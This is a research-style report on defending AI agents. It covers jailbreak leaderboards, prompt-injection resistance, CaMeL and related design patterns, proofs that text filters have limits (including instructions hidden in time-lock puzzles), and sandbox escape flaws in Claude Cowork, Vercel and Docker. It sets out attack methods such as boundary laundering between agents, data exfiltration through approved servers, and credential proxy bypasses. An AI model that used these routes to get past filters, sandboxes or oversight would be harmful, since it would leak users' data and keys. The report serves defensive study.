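Protection against jailbreaks can be very narrow. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies says his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. He attributes improvements in safeguards to developers' effort and investment, not to more capable models. If so, a vendor can't expect its next model to resist sandbox escape prompts better unless the vendor works on that problem specifically.

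The most detailed comparison between companies is *AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research nonprofit FAR.AI. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (July 2026) collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts on requests about weapons and cyberattacks. They counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five subject areas.

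| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit because the researchers found no universal jailbreak from which to calculate a cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) adds that the dollar figures apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they aren't market prices.

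The test also left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses. In February, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a determined attacker has other options. A clean result is also hard to interpret. FAR.AI's test found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 either, although AISI had jailbroken it in six hours. OpenAI's updates may have fixed the weakness, or FAR.AI's fixed set of attacks may have been too weak to find it.

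0DIN, a company that runs a bounty program for AI flaws and sells a scanner for them, reruns its catalog of known jailbreaks on each new model. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The figures are 0DIN's own, and they can't be turned into success rates because Hall doesn't give the size of the catalog. The Fable 5 figure is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to the model before 0DIN had finished. The decline suggests that Anthropic's newer models resist old attacks better, but it is little evidence of how well they resist new ones.

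Such counts also treat all jailbreaks as equally serious. Anthropic disputed a widely publicized jailbreak of Fable 5, saying, according to SecurityWeek's Kovacs, that some of the published outputs didn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating jailbreak severity, which would make counts more informative if other companies adopted it.

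Progress against prompt injection varies by company. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts on one benchmark. That chance fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, but barely changed between GPT-5.5 (20.8%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (20.0%).

Willison describes a public challenge in which about 2,000 people sent 6,000 emails to an assistant running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody got it to reveal its secret. Participants averaged only about three attempts each, so the result is better evidence of resistance to casual attackers than to persistent ones.

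### Do patches fix the underlying vulnerability?

The AI security researcher Javier Rando thinks patches don't fix the underlying vulnerability. In an essay on ICLR Blogposts, a site connected to a machine-learning conference, he compares jailbreaks and patches to a game of whack-a-mole. He argues that researchers learn very little from a small change that revives a patched attack, since they already know the vulnerability is still there. As he describes it, developers start with a model that has hazardous knowledge and can use it, then train it to refuse. A patch adds to the refusals but leaves the knowledge in the model, where another attack can reach it.

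His essay is mainly about which papers are worth writing, and he presents the claim about patches as common knowledge and doesn't test it. Work by Timm and colleagues partly supports it. They rewrote most of the public jailbreaks they collected because they expected vendors to have patched against the exact wording. The same methods still worked with new wording, at least on Grok and Gemini.

Changes between two versions of Grok also fit Rando's argument. The expert combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological misuse on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four subject areas, the number stayed about the same or rose. Grok's developer seems to have protected against biological misuse without stopping the underlying methods, so the same building blocks still worked in other subjects.

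But the Rapid Response results suggest that a patch can stop more than the reported text. One example gave substantial protection against variants of the same method, and Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's combinations. Retraining can even help against an attacker who adapts. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports a test on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in which the researchers trained a new attacker against each version of the model. The attackers succeeded 94% of the time against the original model and 1% of the time against the retrained one (95% interval: 0% to 6%).

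That result is impressive, but the adaptive test covered only one model and one kind of attacker, which had practiced on only 15 harmful requests. A stronger attacker might do much better, as happened with GPT-5.6-Terra. The benefit also depended on the training method and the model. On a small Qwen model, one of the two methods cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 63% to 2%, while the other cut it only to 51%.

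Rando's claim therefore holds for the worst case, but it understates how much a good patch can protect. Training on varied examples often protects against rewordings and moderate changes to a known method. There is much less evidence that it protects against a new method, and protection in one subject may not carry over to others. Rando accepts that systems have become more robust in practice. He attributes most of this improvement to closed products with many components, which also make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the model itself has improved.

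### When a higher cost is enough

Peng and colleagues consider fast patching suitable when each failure does little damage, or when an attacker must use a jailbroken system for a long time to cause serious harm, which gives the vendor time to notice and respond. They warn that fast patching alone may be inadequate where a single output could cause substantial harm.

The time needed to find a new attack matters as much as the speed of the patch. If attackers need *D* hours on average to find a new attack after each fix, and the vendor needs *R* hours to notice and fix it, the system is vulnerable for a fraction *R*/(*D* + *R*) of the time. If an attack takes 6 hours to find and 24 hours to notice and fix, the system is vulnerable 80% of the time. Making attacks 40 times harder to find would reduce this to about 9%, and cutting *R* to one hour would reduce it to about 14%. This assumes that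 somebody is always searching and that the vendor eventually notices every attack. An attacker who uses a new method rarely and keeps it secret can make *R* very long.

Cost deters attackers who make their money from many small thefts. If an attack costs $10,000 to develop and earns $50 per victim, the attacker needs 200 victims to break even. If the vendor blocks it after 100 victims, the attacker loses $5,000. The same $10,000 wouldn't deter someone who values one company's source code at a million dollars.

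The damage a sandbox escape can do depends largely on what the agent can reach. If the agent works on a disposable copy of a project and has no passwords, the owner can usually delete the copy and start again. But if it can read the keys to a company's cloud account, one successful attack may be enough to steal them, and a patch the next day won't undo the theft. Fast patching is still useful in that case while the vendor repairs the sandbox, since a new filter can block the known attack and many of its variants within days.

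## Designs meant to remove a whole class of escape

A vendor can ship a new filter within days, but removing a vulnerability class takes longer because the vendor has to change what the sandbox checks or what the agent can reach. Two computer science papers from the 1970s describe much of what this requires.

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a list of principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, complete mediation, requires a system to check every access to every object, during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. Saltzer and Schroeder also distrusted designs that remember the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since.

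Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in small virtual machines, had two flaws that let some traffic bypass otherwise sound network rules. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) describes a network allowlist that Docker applied to web traffic but not to domain-name lookups, the kind of channel Check Point had used against ChatGPT. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-12539*, Docker restricted network diagnostic messages when it created a network, but not when it rebuilt the network after a restart. Vercel Sandbox, a competing product, filters name lookups under the same policy as other traffic, according to Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*.

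In 1973, Butler Lampson described the related confinement problem, which is how to let a program work on private data without letting it pass the data to anyone else. A program can leak data through files and messages, but also through covert channels, in which it changes something that others can observe, such as how busy it keeps the computer. Total isolation solves the problem but makes most programs useless. Lampson required any program that a confined program calls to be either trusted or confined as well.

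A system can check every request against its rules (complete mediation) and still fail to keep data from leaking (confinement). When ChatGPT leaked data by opening a prepared URL for each character, every request complied with OpenAI's rule.

### Limits on judging text by its meaning

Unlike mediation and confinement, which deal with what a program does, filters evaluate text. Adaptive attackers have beaten nearly every filter that researchers have tested. Two theoretical papers examine whether a much better filter could stop them.

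Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, start from Rice's theorem, which states that no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has a given kind of behavior. A filter that must recognize every malicious program a model reads or writes would have to do this. The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. Glukhov and colleagues concede this but point out that malware detection remains hard in practice.

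Their next result covers texts of limited length. It makes three assumptions:

- The model can encode its output in any way the user asks.
- The user may know a code that the filter doesn't know.
- An encoded harmful text is still harmful if the recipient can decode it.

If a filter allows some texts and forbids others, someone can use the allowed texts as code for the forbidden ones. "The train leaves at nine" could stand for a stolen password, and the filter can't distinguish that use from an ordinary sentence about a train. To be safe, it would have to forbid the sentence, and every other allowed text for the same reason. A filter that perfectly blocks forbidden texts, including coded ones, must therefore allow everything or nothing.

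Real models make mistakes with complicated codes, although a model that can run programs makes fewer. The theorem rules out a perfect output filter, but it doesn't measure how much an imperfect one hinders an attacker.

Glukhov and colleagues also describe attackers who ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble them into something harmful. This works even against filters that look for fixed patterns and ignore meaning. The main exception is a system that can return only pre-approved answers, which is safe but not very useful.

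#### Hiding an instruction from a faster filter

The coding argument concerns outputs, but *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on filtering prompts. The limit depends on the filter being much faster than the model. Vendors want fast filters because a filter that costs as much as the model would double the total cost.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to open. Additional processors don't help because each step needs the result of the one before. An attacker could hide an instruction in a puzzle that takes ten seconds to open. A model that runs for a minute could open it and follow the instruction, but a filter limited to one second couldn't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

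This result also depends on several assumptions. Secure time-lock puzzles must exist, which cryptographers generally believe but have not proven. Innocent prompts must be varied enough for the puzzle to blend in. Most importantly, Ball and colleagues construct a special model that opens puzzles and follows the instructions inside. They prove that such models can exist but do not show that any commercial model is one. They acknowledge that their model may seem contrived, but point out that a software flaw once dismissed as a theoretical curiosity enabled the theft of more than $60 million from the cryptocurrency system Ethereum in 2016.

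Two other versions allow the filter to be as slow as the model or slower, within broad limits. They both require a model built to cooperate with the attacker through a secret or public key, so they describe a sabotaged model better than an ordinary one.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar limit for output filters, even those with more computing power than the model. Their proof assumes that harm is hard to recognize, as in a business plan that saves money by subtly excluding certain clients. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when anyone can easily tell whether an output is harmful.

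#### Why limits on actions escape these results

Violations of many sandbox rules are easy to recognize. The operating system can check whether a file is outside the project folder without knowing why the agent is trying to change it. Rice's theorem implies that no filter can correctly predict what every program will do, but the kernel can enforce the rule without predicting, by allowing or refusing each request to open a file when the program makes it. Even if a puzzle hides an instruction from a filter and the agent obeys it, the kernel still checks which file the agent tries to open.

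Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model cannot make it safe. This is reasonable for harmful text in the worst case. It would be too broad if it covered limits on actions, which are also outside the model but don't depend on judging its intentions.

A rule that ignores meaning can't distinguish an ordinary email to an approved address from one that contains stolen data. It must allow both or block both, unless the system also tracks where the data came from.

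### CaMeL's separation of plan and data

CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps track of where data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

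1. The planner, a language model that sees only the user's request, writes a short program. In this case, the program fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second model, which has no tools. This quarantined model returns a value, such as an address. The interpreter stores the value without showing it to the planner.
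4. The interpreter tags each value. The tags, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) calls sources and readers, record where the value came from and who may read it. A value derived from another one inherits its history.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with a policy. For example, the policy might let the assistant write to known addresses but require the user's consent for any other.

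Suppose the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. The quarantined model reads the instruction but has no tool for forwarding mail, and the program has no forwarding step. The attacker can still make the quarantined model return the stranger's address as Bob's. The policy check covers that case because the interpreter records that the address came from an email and prompts the user before sending.

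Willison proposed the two-model arrangement in 2023. His version lacked the tags, so an attacker could redirect a message by changing the address. He credits the DeepMind paper with showing him this flaw.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "control-flow integrity" for the protection of the plan. An agent has it if trusted information alone determines which sequences of tool calls are possible. Outside text may select a branch that the plan already contains but can't add one. This property doesn't depend on either model resisting hostile text, so an attacker gains nothing from making thousands of attempts instead of one. Protecting data is less automatic because someone has to write the policies.

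#### Several agents, each with CaMeL

Peters-Gill and colleagues report that, on the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL resisted attacks much better than Spotlighting or repeating the user's request, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. Their own study examines what happens when one CaMeL agent gives work to another.

In their experiment, a coordinating agent had a database agent fetch information about job applicants, then told a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database. The database agent and the coordinator both treated it as untrusted data and kept to their plans. But the coordinator put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. The notification agent's planner read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' data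 to an outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They show that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, it threatens every hierarchy of two or more agents in which any tool returns untrusted data. Lampson's rule follows the same logic, since confining a program achieves little if it can pass its data to an unconfined one.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, so the receiving planner never sees untrusted values. They tested it with five language models on MultiAgentDojo, which extends AgentDojo to several agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The problem would have looked solved at 0.2% if the researchers hadn't also built an attack that targets the gap between agents.

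Agents completed fewer tasks with Multi-CaMeL, but the loss tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the strongest ones. The experiments used no data policies, so they didn't measure how well such policies work or how often they would interrupt a user. *CaMeLoT*, another successor from 2026, adds temporal logic (a notation for rules about the order of events) so that software can check a plan before running it.

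#### Agents that have to look at the screen

CaMeL fits poorly with agents that operate a computer through its screen, because these agents normally look at the screen before deciding on each click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the planner write the whole plan in advance, with branches for whatever the screen might show. A separate vision model reports what is on the screen, and the interpreter follows the matching branch.

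Computer-use plans are much larger, averaging 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for an AgentDojo plan. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the design retained up to 57% of the performance of the best ordinary agents. Foerster and colleagues score agents by the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, which is generous because a user may not know which attempt worked. The design improved the performance of small open models by up to 19%, probably because the system prompt gave them ready-made routines for common situations.

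The design keeps outside text from adding steps, but a misleading page can still deceive the vision model, which may then report something that leads the interpreter down a branch the attacker prefers, such as one that opens a malicious site. CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here because they rely on actions with a clear meaning, such as "send email," and the effect of "click at this point" depends entirely on what is on the screen. The researchers tried two cross-checks, one against the page's underlying code and one using a second vision model, and found weaknesses in both. They expect any defense of this part to reduce the risk without eliminating it.

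#### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so it can't protect a plan from text the user pastes into that request. A CaMeL planner given the pasted prompt from Anthropic's internal exercise would probably have written the credential theft into its program. Only a policy on who may read the credentials could then have stopped the theft.

Some tasks also take their steps from untrusted text. If a user asks an agent to install a project by following its README, the planner can't write the plan without reading the README. Foerster and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation of separating the two models. This limitation matters a great deal for coding agents, which often follow instructions in files other people wrote.

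CaMeL can't replace the file and network limits around the agent. If the plan is only to run a project's tests, CaMeL can ensure that the agent does nothing else, but the test program can still try to delete files or contact a server once it starts. The sandbox has to restrain that program.

The policies take work. Willison, who calls CaMeL the first credible defense of this kind that doesn't just add more AI, is uneasy about asking ordinary users to think about security rules. A strict policy may trigger so many consent requests that users stop reading them, and loosening it to reduce the requests lets more data through.

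### Six patterns that give up general-purpose agents

CaMeL is designed to keep an agent useful for a wide range of tasks. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts instead with the tasks an agent needs to do. Its principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The paper presents six patterns that follow this principle to different degrees.

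| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Influence the choice, if the text is in the user's request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer for that document wrong |
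| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted values by reference and never reads them | Change the values |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Change the values the program handles |
| Context minimization | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the action taken before the removal |

CaMeL is an example of "code, then execute", with tags and policies added to protect the values. The simpler patterns don't need them because they have less to protect. For instance, a map-reduce agent that looks for invoices uses a separate model to check each file, so a malicious file can at worst be misclassified as an invoice, which an attacker could also achieve by sending a fake invoice.

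These patterns limit each agent to certain jobs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply them to ten kinds of agent. Four patterns suit an assistant that finds and moves files, but only the dual LLM pattern suits a software engineering agent. They think general-purpose agents that depend on today's kind of language model probably can't offer reliable guarantees. Most of the products in the case histories and audits are general-purpose agents, so their vendors would have to remove features to adopt the stricter patterns.

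### Memory safety in Android

These agent designs are so new that there is little long-term evidence on them. Android offers a longer record of a company trying to eliminate one vulnerability class, memory errors, from a very large product. In a memory error, a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't touch.

C and C++ rely largely on programmers to avoid memory errors. Google began writing new Android code in memory-safe languages, including Rust, whose compiler rejects code that could misuse memory or adds checks that stop the program before the misuse happens. Google left most of the old code in place. Memory flaws in old code become rarer as people find and fix them, so writing new code in memory-safe languages was enough to reduce the total number of these flaws.

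Android had 223 memory safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Over the same period, memory safety vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% of all Android vulnerabilities, according to The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%*. In 2025 the share dropped below 20% for the first time, as Google's Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android*. The falling count shows that memory errors declined, whereas the share alone could have fallen because other flaws became more common.

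Vander Stoep also reports that Google had found one potential memory safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. Chance alone can't explain that gap, because even the upper end of a 95% interval around a single finding is about 1.1 per million, some 900 times lower than the C and C++ rate. The comparison probably overstates Rust's advantage, though, because researchers have had many more years to find the flaws in the older code.

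The single finding was in "unsafe" Rust, the roughly 4% of the code where programmers can do things the compiler can't verify. Google fixed it before release. A second layer of protection, in Android's memory system, would have kept attackers from exploiting it anyway.

Adopting Rust also seems to have saved enough work to offset part of the effort it took. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and Google withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. These are Google's own figures, and engineers who choose Rust may differ from those who don't, although Vander Stoep says many work in both languages. Google still had to train its programmers and wait several years for the results.

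When Google adopted Rust in Android, it stopped relying on each programmer to remember memory-safety rules and had the compiler enforce them on nearly every path. A sandbox vendor does much the same when it has the kernel check every file access instead of asking each tool's developer to do it. Rust itself wouldn't have fixed n8n's denylist or Cursor's folder rule, because neither flaw was a memory error.

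### Flaws in the isolation itself

Strong isolation limits what a hijacked agent can reach, but it is itself software, and someone has to decide what to share with the isolated environment. Several products from 2026 put agents in virtual machines or behind strict network filters and still had serious flaws.

#### SharedRoot in Claude Cowork

On a Mac, Anthropic's Claude Cowork runs the agent's work in a Linux virtual machine, and users connect the folders they want Claude to use. The Hacker News reports that Cowork nevertheless shared the Mac's entire disk with the virtual machine, with read and write access, and hid it from everyone except the virtual machine's administrator. An agent that gained administrator rights there could therefore read and change files across the Mac with the user's permissions.

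The security company Accomplish AI, which named the flaw SharedRoot, showed that an agent could gain those rights through a recently disclosed bug in the virtual machine's kernel. It estimated that about 500,000 macOS users had run Cowork in this way. Anthropic closed the report as informative and did not issue a fix. Newer versions of Cowork run tasks in the cloud by default, so most people are no longer exposed, but those who choose to run them locally still are.

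Updating the kernel would block the reported attack. Oren Yomtov, who worked on the research, argues that this wouldn't help for long, because similar flaws regularly appear in this part of Linux, leaving its users "structurally one bug behind". Accomplish AI recommends sharing only the connected folders with the virtual machine, or at least making the rest of the disk read-only. If only those folders were shared, an attacker who took over the whole virtual machine would find none of the user's other files. The files Cowork was supposed to keep out of the virtual machine were already accessible there, so its protection only appeared to be structural in the taxonomy's terms.

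Anthropic also rejected a report from the company Armadin, which had found a way to take control of Cowork's sandbox on Windows and remove its network restrictions. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) says that Anthropic replied within four days that an attacker would already have to be running code on the user's computer. That objection is stronger than any that would apply to SharedRoot, because someone who can already run code outside the sandbox has less need to escape from it. In Accomplish AI's demonstration, the attack began inside the agent's own session.

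In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Trail of Bits), Dinaburg (2026) tested a model that OpenAI built for security work and concluded that developers can no longer assume an ordinary virtual machine alone will contain a sufficiently advanced agent.

#### An approved server that passes data on

Vercel Sandbox lets developers limit an agent's connections to approved hosts. In October 2026, the security company AIR reported that an agent could get data past this limit without contacting an unapproved server. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, explains that the agent sends something to an approved server, and processing it causes that server to contact the attacker's machine, so the sandbox detects only a permitted connection.

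AIR told Smalley that it had found no evidence of real attacks. When AIR contacted Vercel, the company said it needed time because it didn't yet know how to fix the flaw. A complete fix may be beyond Vercel's control, since the data leaves from a server someone else operates. Vercel had already warned in its documentation that an allowlist restricts which host name a connection uses, but not which application behind that host answers.

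Lampson's rule applies here because an approved server is a program that the confined agent may call, so someone must either trust it not to pass data on or confine it too. An allowlist contains the hosts the operator is willing to trust, but most operators probably approve hosts because the agent needs them, without examining what each one does with the data it receives. A shorter list leaves fewer servers to trust or confine, and an agent that holds no secrets has little to leak through them.

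#### Thirteen integrations with one credential check

Keeping secrets out of the sandbox is a common goal. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that credentials which never enter a sandbox can't be stolen from it, whatever the agent does. Vercel and Docker both keep keys outside the sandbox, where a proxy adds them to the agent's outgoing requests.

The proxy then has to determine correctly where each key may go. In Docker Sandboxes, developers can install third-party kits that set up an agent. When a developer approved a kit, Docker recorded which hosts could receive the keys. *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, explains that later checks verified only that the developer had approved the service, such as OpenAI or GitHub, and did not compare the destination with the recorded hosts. A malicious update to the kit could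 name a different destination, and the proxy would send the real key there without requiring new approval. The log would show an ordinary permitted connection, with no sign that a key had been sent.

Saltzer and Schroeder saw this danger in remembered permissions. Docker stored the developer's approval but didn't check whether the request was still the one they had approved.

All thirteen built-in integrations, including those for OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Google, were vulnerable because they used the same code. The flaw, CVE-2026-136998, affected versions from 0.43.0 up to the fixed release. According to PCQuest, a single release, version 0.55.0 of November 30, 2026, fixed all the integrations. The new version checks each destination against the approved ones. It also ignores any approval that lists no destination, so an incomplete record leads to a refusal instead of a leak.

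The GhostApproval flaw, by contrast, needed a separate fix from each of six vendors. Sharing one implementation increases the damage from a mistake, but it lets one team correct the mistake everywhere. Users still have to install the release, and anyone whose key may have leaked has to replace it.

#### What still crosses Docker's boundary

Even when the proxy works correctly, an agent can often use a credential that it can't copy. According to Docker's own account, reported in @IT's Japanese article *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃”*, code in Docker's sandbox can't read the user's login keys, but it can ask a service outside the sandbox to authenticate with them while the sandbox runs. Network rules then determine which servers the code can log in to.

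Docker also warns about two shared places. By default, the agent works on the user's real project folder, so a file it changes there may take effect later when the user runs Git or builds the project. Pillar found the same weakness in other products. Users can avoid this by giving the agent a separate copy of the project, but they then have to review the changes and bring them back. The other is a store of agent skills, where an agent in one sandbox can alter a skill that an agent in another sandbox later loads.

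### What each design removes and what it costs

These designs deal with different failures, so a vendor can combine them. Suppose a coding agent reads a README with a hidden instruction to upload the user's cloud keys. Under CaMeL, the instruction can't add an upload to a plan that the planner wrote before the agent read the file. If the user told the agent to follow the README and the upload became part of the plan, running the agent in a virtual machine without the keys would protect them. But the private source code would be in the virtual machine, and only the network limits could stop the agent from sending it out.

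| Design | Class it removes | What it must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Outside text that adds steps to the plan; with good policies, also data sent to the wrong recipient | The user's request, the interpreter and the policies | Fewer completed tasks, policies to maintain and requests for consent |
| Multi-CaMeL | The same class when agents give work to each other | The same parts in every agent, and the separation of instructions from data | A further loss of completed tasks, smaller with stronger models |
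| Restrictive design patterns | Outside text that triggers actions beyond a fixed list or plan | The code that enforces the list and restricts what the reading model returns | The agent can do only certain jobs |
| Memory-safe languages | Most memory errors in new code | The compiler and the small share of unsafe code | Training and years of gradual replacement |
| Virtual machine with only the project inside | Access to the user's other files | The virtualization software and the list of what the host shares | Work to set up, and changes to review and copy back |
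| Network allowlist | Direct connections to unlisted hosts | The filter and every approved server | Blocked downloads until someone approves a host |
| Keys added by an outside proxy | Copying keys from inside the sandbox | The proxy and its record of approved destinations | Support for each service, and a single point of failure |
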